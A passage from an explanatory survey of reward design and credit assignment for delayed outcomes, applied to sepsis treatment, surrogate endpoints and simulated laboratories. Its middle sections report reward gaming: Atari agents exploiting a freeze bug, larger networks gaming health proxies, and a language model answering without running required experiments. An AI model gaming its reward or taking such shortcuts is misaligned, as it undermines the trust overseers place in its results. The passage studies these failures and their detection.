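"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" compared its method, RUDDER, with several forms of potential-based shaping on a small task with 20 moves, of which only the first two mattered. The right opening lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right opening much faster, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari video games, where RUDDER learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 games and slower on 20, and had the higher final score on 29. The gains were largest on games with long delays.

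Hospital records add *confounding*, a problem these games lack. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill in ways the chart does not record. Illness then affects both the treatment and the outcome, which creates a misleading link between them. Predicted survival drops whenever a patient gets the drug, so the drug receives a negative reward for the illness that prompted its use. The final correction restores the total for each patient, but the drug keeps its negative reward.

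### Learning from goals reached by accident

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that gets its training signal from failures. The paper compares this to a hockey player learning from a shot that misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player still learns something about aiming.

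The policy takes both the state and a goal as inputs. After each episode, the algorithm stores the record with its original goal, then stores a second copy with the goal changed to one the system reached and the rewards recalculated. This requires a way to tell which goal each state achieves, and the choice of goal must affect only what the system does, not how the world responds.

In a simple test, each action flipped one bit in a row of 0s and 1s, and the system received −1 at each step until the row matched a target. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelled goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, with rewards only for success or failure. The standard algorithm failed at all three, but the version with relabelled goals learned them almost perfectly. On a real robot,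 their policy for picking up the box succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it to tolerate errors in the box's estimated position.

They also tried replacing the success-or-failure reward with several rewards based on the box's distance from its target. None of these worked, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy early pushes moved the box the wrong way and brought penalties. The theorem by Ng and colleagues did not apply because the distance rewards replaced the original reward instead of adding to it.

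Relabelling works for a robot arm because its goals are close to one another. A push that moves a box 10 centimetres is useful evidence about how to move it 12. Similarly, when a laboratory is trying to make an alloy of a given hardness, a sample that is too soft still shows how to make a softer alloy. Later work such as *GCHR* (2025) builds on relabelling.

When a patient dies, death is the only goal available for relabelling the record. The system then learns from that record how to reach an outcome nobody wants, and no series of intermediate goals leads from there to survival. Recovery to a given blood pressure could serve as a goal, but the system would then learn to control blood pressure rather than to keep patients alive.

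A second problem is that, when results depend on chance, relabelling overrates actions that happened to turn out well. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that relabelling gives correct values on average when each action in a given state always has the same result and every goal is reachable.

Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment with 80 per cent survival and another 100 receive one with 50 per cent. Relabelling adds a copy of each record with the goal changed to the actual outcome. For the better treatment, the copies of the 80 survivors' records add 80 successes at the goal "survive". The copies of the other 20 records count as successes at the goal "die", so they do not enter the survival figures. The apparent survival rate rises to 160 out of 180, or 89 per cent. For the worse treatment it rises to 100 out of 150, or 67 per cent, so the error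 inflates the worse treatment's rate more.

The better treatment still scores higher in this example, but it may not when there are several decisions. Blier and Ollivier built an environment with an extra action that sends the system to a random state and leaves it stuck there. Relabelling makes this action look like a good way to reach wherever it happened to lead, and the system learns to choose it every time. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the relabelled records, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments that involve chance. This corrects the estimates in the treatment example, but survival still has no neighbouring goals to learn from.

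### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment keeps the original goal and changes the question. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how likely it is, given the outcome, that the system had taken a particular action. If the outcome makes the action no more or less likely, the action probably had nothing to do with it. One version of the method multiplies the return by

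1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,z)

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and h(a|s,z) is the probability that it had chosen a, given that the return turned out to be z.

In the fluid example, suppose a coin toss decides the third dose, and survival is 81 per cent with less fluid and 79 per cent with more. Among survivors, 50.6 per cent had received less fluid. For each survivor who received less fluid, the formula gives that decision a credit of about 0.012, whereas the simple policy gradient would multiply by the full return of 1. The credit averages 0.01 over everyone who received less fluid, including those who died, which is exactly the difference between 81 per cent survival with that dose and the 80 per cent average under the coin toss.

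This removes most of the noise, but only if the 50.6 per cent figure is already known. The system has to estimate it from the same patients. Among those who died, 47.5 per cent had received less fluid, and distinguishing 50.6 from 47.5 per cent takes about 12,600 patients at the usual error rates, the same number as in the randomised trial. For a single decision and a single yes-or-no outcome, the method changes which quantity has to be estimated but does not reduce the number of patients needed.

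The method can help more when the system also observes what happened between the action and the outcome. Another version calculates the probability of an action given a later state, so it can ignore rewards from states that the action did not affect. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each, and left larger problems to future work. In one task, the first decision determined the final result, with random rewards in between. The version based on later states handled this noise best, while the version based on the return did about as well as a standard method because it first had to learn the distribution of the noise. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data among the open questions.

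*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows a language model what eventually happened and uses the model's own knowledge to estimate which actions led to it, without training a separate model. That may work well for tasks the model understands, but the model's existing beliefs then determine how credit for a real outcome is divided. In the fluid example, a model that had learned from medical textbooks that less fluid is dangerous would probably credit survival to some other decision.

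### Bonuses for exploring

All the methods so far need some informative outcomes to work with. *Exploration bonuses* encourage a system to look for them by paying it to visit unfamiliar states. A common version, which Andrychowicz and colleagues used for comparison, adds

α / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 0.1, a state that the system has visited four times earns 0.05, and one that it has visited 400 times earns 0.005. Other versions pay for states where the system's predictions are poor.

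Exploration bonuses help only if the system can cover a reasonable share of the possible states. A 40-bit state has about a trillion possible values, and Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that no exploration bonus would make searching them practical. In the three robot tasks, a count-based bonus led to some progress on sliding the puck but none on the other two.

Novelty bonuses generally do not have the potential-based form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an uncorrected bonus can make a system prefer novelty to completing its task. This would be dangerous in a hospital, where the least familiar states include those of patients at extreme risk. A bonus of 0.05 for reaching a rare condition would outweigh a treatment effect of 2 percentage points on survival.

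For tasks that end, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a way to convert any bonus into an extended potential-based form without changing which policies are best. As before, the rewards the system receives for novelty during an episode must cancel out by the end. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so patients treated while the system is learning would still bear the risks of its exploration.

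### Replacing the outcome with an earlier one

Every method that keeps the real outcome in the reward requires waiting for that outcome. If survival takes two years to measure, shaping and redistribution can reduce the number of patients needed, but the first result still arrives after two years. Using a surrogate outcome instead shortens the wait.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. In practice, the treatment must affect both, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the following condition must hold:

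P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, meaning that once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received does not change the predicted outcome.

Suppose half the infected patients have normal blood pressure by the next morning, and 90 per cent of these survive, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. If a treatment raises the share with normal blood pressure by 10 percentage points, and affects survival only through blood pressure, survival should rise by 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points. A trial could then measure blood pressure instead of survival, which would require far fewer patients.

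The condition can fail if the treatment also affects survival in another way. If the drug also damages the kidneys, lowering survival by 3 points, its true effect is a loss of 1 point, but the calculation still gives a gain of 2. The condition can also fail if the surrogate is only a sign of the patient's health. Patients whose blood pressure recovers on its own may survive because their infection is clearing, and a drug that raises blood pressure without treating the infection would not help them.

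*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) extended this idea to many surrogates at once. Researchers use older records, which contain both the surrogates and the long-term outcome, to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the surrogates. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction in the two arms. In a job-training experiment in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. Designers of a physical-activity app have since used a surrogate index as a reward.

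Using several surrogates makes it more likely that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through them. For example, adding kidney function to blood pressure would reveal the damage from the drug above. The method also assumes that surrogates and outcome are linked in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records. Nobody can fully check either assumption until the new treatment's long-term outcomes arrive, and by then the index is no longer needed.

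### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by enrolling patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with a drug and randomly assigning them to that drug or a placebo.

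In 1989 the investigators announced that they had stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but there were 43 such deaths among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo.

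Extra heartbeats met part of Prentice's criterion, since they predicted death and the drugs reduced them. But patients who had few extra beats because of a drug were at higher risk than patients who had few to begin with. A learning system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have become more and more likely to prescribe these drugs, and its reward would not have reflected the deaths.

Adding more surrogates might not have helped either. Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and dangerous but survivable rhythms, were about equally common in both groups, so an index built from all of them could easily have missed the harm. Counting deaths did not require an enormous trial, since the sample-size formula gives about 370 patients per arm for a difference this large.

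A surrogate like this one is safer to use as the potential in a shaped reward. If suppressing the extra beats raises the potential from 0 to 0.05, the system earns 0.05 when the drug suppresses them and loses it at the end, so on average the drug still scores 0.048 below placebo because of the additional deaths. The surrogate would make the system more likely to try the drug early on, but survival outcomes would eventually outweigh that effect. Researchers would still have to follow patients until the real outcome is known.

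### Paying to measure what is missing

None of these changes recovers an outcome that nobody recorded. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that can choose whether to measure, for example by sending a survey to the user of a health app. Frequent surveys annoy people and may make them stop responding to the app, so the system has to learn when a survey is worth sending. If only the reward is hidden, the system can send fewer surveys as its estimates improve, but it may have to keep sending them if choosing the next action also requires information about the person's current condition. This works for people who can still be reached, but not for the patients who moved to a hospital that never reports back.

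The table compares the methods, keeping delay counted in decisions apart from delay in calendar time.

| Method | What it preserves | What it needs in advance | Which defects it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The best policy and the order of actions in each state | A potential for every state, set to zero at the end | Sparseness and delay in decisions; also the risk of a poor surrogate, if the surrogate is only the potential |
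| Return redistribution (RUDDER) | Each episode's total reward, and therefore the best policy, when γ is 1 | Completed episodes from which to predict the return | Sparseness and delay in decisions; noise, if the predictions are good |
| Goal relabelling | Correct action values, if results do not depend on chance | A way to tell which goal each state achieves | Sparseness |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Correct action values on average, if the hindsight probabilities are right | Enough outcomes to learn those probabilities | Delay in decisions and noise |
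| Exploration bonus | Nothing in general; the best policy, if converted to potential-based form | A measure of how unfamiliar each state is | Sparseness |
| Surrogate index | The average effect on the real outcome, if the surrogates carry all of it | Older records that link the surrogates to the outcome in the same way | Delay in time and noise, at the price of relying on surrogates |
| Active measuring | The original reward | A model of how measuring affects people later | Missing outcomes, where people can still be reached |

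## Experiments in simulated patients and simulated laboratories

The guarantees for shaping, surrogates and the other methods depend on conditions that nobody can fully check in a hospital. Hospital records often lack the true outcome, and a trial measures it only for the treatments it compares. A simulator records the true outcome of every run, so researchers can check the conditions there. They can train a system on one reward, score it on the outcome that matters, and count how often the two differ.

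Researchers can also run the same simulated patient twice with one decision changed. Suppose giving less fluid at the third decision saves 2 patients in 100 and harms nobody. If the simulator keeps all chance events the same in both runs, running about 400 patients twice is enough to detect the effect, whereas a randomised trial would need 12,600 patients. But the result holds only under the simulator's rules, which may not match how real patients respond.

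### Taking the intermediate rewards away

A simulator makes it easy to test how much a sparse reward hurts, because a programmer can remove the intermediate rewards and change nothing else. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, did this for battles in the video game StarCraft and for a moon lander. The dense version of a battle rewarded damage and kills along the way, and the sparse version rewarded only the final result. A third task, in which the system must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, originally had a sparse reward, so they added potential-based shaping to make a dense version.

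The researchers compared two ways of finding a policy. In the first, conventional reinforcement learning algorithms learned by trial and error over 2 to 10 million steps. In the second, a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running the GPT-6 Astra model, read the simulator's source code and wrote an ordinary program to choose the actions. The agent could test and revise the program over at most 1,600 episodes per task. For the sparse version, the researchers also removed the intermediate rewards from the code the agent read. The table gives the percentage of episodes won or completed, averaged over three runs.

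| Task | Conventional, dense | Conventional, sparse | Coding agent, dense | Coding agent, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 69.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 Marines against 9 Marines | 94.8 | 0 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 6.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Corridor battle | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Key and door | 11.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

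In the moon lander task, the sparse reward was 100 for a landing, −100 for a crash and 0 for running out of time. In windy conditions, the conventional algorithm averaged −18.7, so it landed at most 41 per cent of the time. The coding agent's programs averaged 97.3, so they landed at least 97 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues say sparse rewards barely changed the coding agent's results in the battles and the key-and-door task, but its win rate with the Marines fell by 30 percentage points. The zeros in the conventional column also depend on the choice of algorithm. DreamerV3, a conventional method that learns its own model of the environment and practises inside it, reached 80 per cent success on the original key-and-door task in all three runs. It took 400,000 steps on average, whereas the coding agent needed 1,789.

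Reading the source code explains only part of the agent's success. The agent also solved the original key-and-door task every time without the code, using a description of the task and feedback from its test runs. The language model had already learned what keys and doors are for, so the agent had much less to discover by chance.

### Why nobody can read a patient's source code

A game's source code specifies exactly how far a soldier can shoot and what ends the battle, but no comparable text exists for a patient. A physiology textbook describes how fluid generally affects blood pressure, but it doesn't contain the rule that determines whether a particular patient survives after a third dose of fluid.

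The source code of a patient simulator contains only what its programmers believed about the disease. An agent that read this code would fit its treatment policy to the simulated disease, including any mistakes in the simulation. An agent that learns by trial and error can also exploit such mistakes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents that were rewarded in the Atari game Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so they collected the reward without flying.

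Zhang and colleagues suggest using digital twins, detailed computer models of real systems, to help put their method into practice, but warn that differences between a model and reality could make the resulting policies unreliable. Their method was weaker at precise continuous control. On simulated walking robots, using only stored data, its programs averaged 59.9 on a standard scale, against 80.6 for the best conventional method. Adjusting a drug dose from hour to hour may be more like controlling these robots than like unlocking a door.

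### Wrong rewards for blood glucose and a pandemic

Pan and colleagues deliberately trained systems on nine wrong rewards in four simulated environments, two of which concern health. Each wrong reward was a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the true objective. When the researchers varied the size of the neural networks, larger networks scored higher on the proxy but worse on the true objective in five of the nine cases.

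The first health environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes and extends a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the system receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy was a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true objective was a low expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The study priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. Because the larger network's treatment cost more overall, it must have used more than that many extra units for each visit it prevented.

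Whether this is reward gaming depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but a patient with generous insurance might be happy with the larger network's treatment.

The second health environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the system receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions. The proxy combined infections with the severity of the restrictions, and the true objective also included the political cost of the restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but strict rules came when the public could see little sign of an epidemic. The true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size, so results from smaller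 networks gave little warning of the drop.

In both environments the harm came from a cost that the proxy left out. Unlike the heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, neither system improved a health measurement while making people sicker. In the epidemic environment, a proxy that gave too little weight to health did not reduce the true reward. These experiments show that gaming can happen in a health simulator and that greater capability can make it worse, but they can't show how often a typical medical surrogate would fail.

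The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even after training, so a high correlation did not rule out gaming. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the epidemic environment, three detectors scored 45, 60 and 88 per cent. The detector that scored 88 per cent there scored only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks, so these results offer little guidance for choosing a detector for a new problem.

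### Staying close to existing practice

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under current behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward gaming on this observation. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that a *base policy*, such as what doctors do now, produces. Gaming occurs if training on the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. By this definition, a system trained to suppress extra heartbeats with the heart drugs would have been gaming its reward.

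The remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this gives a minimum for the improvement in the true reward. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how different the two policies are. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy reaches each combination of state and action by how often the base policy does, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the base policy's behaviour.

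The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is unrelated to it. A policy that differs from the base policy by χ² can raise the remainder by at most √χ² of the remainder's standard deviations, so any proxy gain beyond what the remainder could contribute must reflect a real improvement. If r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the same change does not guarantee any improvement.

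Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares only the two policies' actions. Small differences in action can add up in a patient. For example, a system might give slightly more insulin than usual every five minutes. Each dose would look normal, but by evening the patient would be in a condition that the base policy never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that also compares the states the two policies reach. They estimate it with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

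They tested the method on the glucose and epidemic simulators, a traffic simulator and a language model trained on human feedback. In all four cases, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while adding the new penalty gave a higher one. Penalising only differences in action was harder to tune, and in some environments they struggled to find a setting that both prevented gaming and allowed much improvement.

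In medicine, the method is seriously limited because it can't discover good treatments that doctors wrongly avoid. If no doctor has ever given less fluid at the third decision, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so the penalty rules that policy out. The method is therefore better suited to improving the mix of treatments already in use. The right size of the penalty also depends on r, which a hospital can estimate only from patients whose true outcomes it knows.

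### A reward that no clinician could measure

A simulator also lets designers reward quantities that nobody can measure in a real patient. *Preparing for the next pandemic* (Cockrell, Larie and An, 2022) used a model of severe inflammation in which immune cells and signalling molecules called cytokines interact on a grid representing the lining of the blood vessels. Without treatment, 61 per cent of simulated patients recovered within 21 days and 39 per cent died. Every six hours, the learning system received the levels of 11 cytokines and related molecules, and could raise or lower six cytokines for which drugs exist.

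Its reward had three parts:

- for healing: 1000 × 0.999^step
- for death: 0.999^step − 1000
- after each action: D_before − D_after − Σ|aᵢ|

Here "step" is the time at which the episode ends, D is the total damage to the simulated cells, and aᵢ is the strength of the intervention on cytokine i. The last part rewards the system for reducing damage and penalizes every intervention, to discourage unnecessary treatment.

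Without discounting, the damage terms cancel as shaping rewards do, leaving the damage at the start minus the damage at the end. A patient counts as healed when damage falls below 100 and as dead when it passes 8,160, so these terms give recovery about 8,060 points more than death. The rewards for healing and death add at most 2,000 to that gap, so the damage terms account for most of the difference even though they were meant as an intermediate reward.

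The other two formulas also give odd results. Cockrell and colleagues wanted to penalize an early death more than a late one, but their formula gives −999 for an immediate death and almost −1,000 for a late one. The paper also gives two figures for the number of steps in 21 days, 500 and 5,000. The reward for healing on the last day is about 600 with the first and about 7 with the second. In a simulator, researchers can check whether such details matter by counting how many patients recover.

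After training, 90 of 100 simulated patients recovered. Some treated patients neither healed nor died within 21 days, which never happened without treatment. The reward is higher for this outcome than for death, because a patient who is alive but ill has less damage at the end. Cockrell and colleagues counted these patients as recovered only if their damage was below 600, a level from which patients always went on to heal.

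They then tested the policy on four combinations of infection and patient resilience that were not used in training. Recovery rose from 25 to 81 per cent, 16 to 56, 19 to 52 and 37 to 83. All four tests used the same model of inflammation, so they could not reveal a mistake in that model. Such a mistake is plausible, because drugs that act on cytokines have repeatedly looked promising for sepsis and then failed in trials.

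Clinicians cannot measure the total damage in a patient's body. The system used this number only to compute its reward and based its actions on the levels of the 11 molecules alone, so doctors could in principle use the finished policy without knowing the damage. They would still need blood tests for all 11 molecules every six hours, which hospitals do not have. If the policy performed badly, doctors could not retrain it on real patients with the same reward. They would have to use a surrogate, such as a severity score, or wait to see whether patients survived.

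### Replication studies in a simulated laboratory

Simulated laboratories can test a different skill, deciding which experiment to run and what its results mean. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of such environments for language models. Each has a hidden fact, such as which part of a circuit is faulty, and a program called a *verifier* checks the model's final answer.

Before admitting a difficulty level, Lorup tests it with simple scripted programs. A program that reasons properly must succeed at least 75 per cent of the time. The best program that skips the reasoning may succeed at most 25 per cent of the time, and programs that use particular shortcuts at most 35 per cent. These tests catch some forms of reward gaming before training starts, but only those that someone has scripted.

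In a separate training study, Lorup built simulated replication tasks. The model receives a claim about a treatment, the laboratory's original data, a log of quality problems, a budget for new experiments and the laboratory's decision rules. It has seven tool calls to analyse the data, give a first decision on the claim, design and run a replication, and analyse the new results. It then decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to report that the evidence is insufficient.

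Researchers often count the wrong units. Suppose a laboratory keeps 40 mice in eight cages and gives a drug to every mouse in some of the cages. Mice in the same cage share food and infections, so the experiment has eight independent units. Analyzing it as if it had 40 will make chance differences look convincing.

The verifier repeats every analysis that the model cites. It accepts the work only if the model used the right units, excluded only data that the log justifies excluding, followed the decision rules, stayed within budget and took every number from the brief or a tool result. The model receives a single reward at the end, which is 1 if the work meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise. Because the checks test procedure, a model that runs a replication well earns the reward even if chance leads it to the wrong conclusion. This removes much of the noise that would come from rewarding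 the model for being right about the treatment.

Lorup trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 384 of these tasks, with eight attempts at each. The training compared each attempt with the average of the eight, so the model learned nothing from a task if all eight attempts failed. If all tasks were equally hard, this would happen on about 14 per cent of them at the model's initial success rate of 22 per cent, and on about 92 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent. The sparse reward was workable largely because the model could already do some of the tasks.

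The model's success rate on 30 replication tasks it had not seen in training rose from 22.1 to 72.1 per cent. The improvement did not carry over to method-comparison tasks, in which the model must decide whether a new medical analyser gives the same results as an established method. The model chooses how many patient samples to measure and over what range, and the verifier checks its answer against the simulated analyser's hidden properties. Success on these tasks went from nine of 64 attempts (14.1 per cent) to eight (12.5 per cent).

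A second training run replaced a third of the replication tasks with method-comparison tasks. The resulting model scored 58.3 per cent on replication and 32.8 per cent on method comparison, so it could improve at the second task when trained on it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the method-comparison test contained only eight different tasks.

Wider tests also suggest that the model learned something fairly narrow. Its score on a broader benchmark of laboratory data analysis rose from 50.1 to 60.5 per cent, mainly because it finished more of its answers in the required format. On questions that it answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64 per cent. On 38 workflows built from real cancer-biology experiments, its average score rose only from 44.7 to 45.4 per cent.

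Lorup also trained the model on the main suite by a simpler method, repeatedly fine-tuning it on successful attempts, including some by stronger models. In the family of questions about cause and effect, overall success hardly changed, from 8 to 10 of 72 attempts. But on questions about a joint effect, the model answered from existing observations, without running the relevant experiment, 19 of 24 times, up from 5 of 23 before this training. Such answers are right only 7 to 16 per cent of the time, but a lucky estimate earns the same reward as a proper experiment. Because the simulator records every experiment, Lorup recommends training only on successful attempts that include the required one.

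## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Hospital records contain the outcomes of real patients, which a simulator lacks. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from these records of past decisions, without trying new decisions on patients. It also does not need to wait for outcomes, because a death 80 days after treatment, for example, is already in the database. It still has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which decisions contributed to the outcome.

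### Why sepsis became the standard test

Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, cite an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Doctors have general guidelines but no agreed rule for adjusting treatment to the individual patient. They repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each patient therefore supplies many decisions and one outcome. The data are also easy to get, because a Boston hospital has released anonymised intensive-care records in the MIMIC databases.

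The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from 17,083 MIMIC admissions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour windows, which gives at most 18 decisions per patient. For each window, they recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They sorted each into five levels, one for no dose and four that split the doses doctors had given into equal-sized groups, which makes 25 possible actions. The top fluid level starts at about 530 millilitres, so 600 millilitres and two litres count as the same level.

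Komorowski and colleagues also grouped patients' readings into 750 states. With 25 actions in each state, the system had 18,750 combinations to learn from at most 246,000 decisions in the training records, or about 13 per combination. Doctors choose some doses far more often than others, so many combinations have almost no data. The researchers therefore discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the system to treatments that doctors already used fairly often.

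Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared windows of one to eight hours in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*. Shorter windows captured finer changes and led to higher estimated returns, but one-hour and two-hour windows had many missing readings, so a four-hour window is a compromise.

### Rewarding survival alone

The AI Clinician's reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and 0 at every other step. The discount factor is 0.99. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) consider such a reward simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on a severity score. However, it is sparse and leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter hospital stay.

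Even this reward requires choosing when to measure survival. Among the MIMIC patients, 7.4 per cent died in intensive care, 11.3 per cent in hospital and 18.9 per cent within 90 days. A reward for leaving intensive care alive would therefore count as successes about three in five of the patients who died within 90 days.

### Adding organ failure and lactate

Raghu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, made that choice, with a final reward of +15 for surviving intensive care and −15 for dying there. To reduce the sparseness, they added a reward after each window:

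r = C₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 (healthy) to 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so one extreme lactate reading can't outweigh everything else. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses this earlier work's weights, C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2.

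These numbers set the relative weight of each outcome. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so a change of one percentage point in the chance of survival changes the expected reward by 0.3. If lactate rises by 1 millimole per litre, the reward falls by 1.52, about as much as for a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar formula with C₁ = −1, C₂ = −2 and a final reward of ±25, and its weights come from trying several sets. The table gives the drop in the chance of survival that would lower the expected reward as much as each of two events, ignoring discounting.

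| Reward | Gap between survival and death | Lactate rises by 1 | SOFA rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Raghu and colleagues | 30 | 5.1 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | 50 | 3.0 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points |

The last column matters because SOFA partly measures the treatment itself. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor scores 1 for circulation, while a patient on any dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, scores at least 3. Starting the drug can therefore add 2 points before it has had time to help or harm. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly penalizes vasopressor dose in a separate task on low blood pressure. The reward in that task is highest when mean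 arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) is between 65 and 80 mmHg, and it includes a separate penalty for lactate.

The tanh function also creates a loophole. If lactate rises by 4 in one window, the agent loses 2.0 points. If lactate then falls by 1 in each of the next four windows, the agent gains 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the agent has a net gain of 4.1 points, as much as for a 14-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. The agent could exploit this only if its doses could produce such a pattern. Potential-based rewards would cancel out, but Riachi and colleagues point out that these rewards are not potential-based.

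The 2022 version also subtracts 0.1 per SOFA point in every window, whether or not the score changes. Six windows at a score of 12 reduce the total reward by 7.2. Immediate death therefore has a higher expected reward than those six windows of treatment, unless treatment offers at least a 14 per cent chance of survival.

### Rewarding a fall in predicted risk

A third design replaces the severity score with a prediction. Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to estimate the probability of death from a patient's current readings. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death:

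r = log[ f(o) / (1 − f(o)) ] − log[ f(o′) / (1 − f(o′)) ]

where f(o) is the predicted probability before the treatment and f(o′) the probability after it.

This gives feedback after every decision, in units related to survival, but the log-odds scale gives more weight to patients who are already fairly safe. Reducing the risk of death from 30 to 20 per cent earns 0.54 and would save ten patients in a hundred, while reducing it from 2 to 1 per cent earns 0.70 and would save only one.

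Riachi and colleagues also object that the predictions depend on how doctors treated the patients in the records. If doctors usually respond to a certain reading with a harmful dose, the model will rate that reading as dangerous. A policy that responds with a better dose will still lose reward whenever a patient reaches that reading.

### How many low readings equal a kidney injury?

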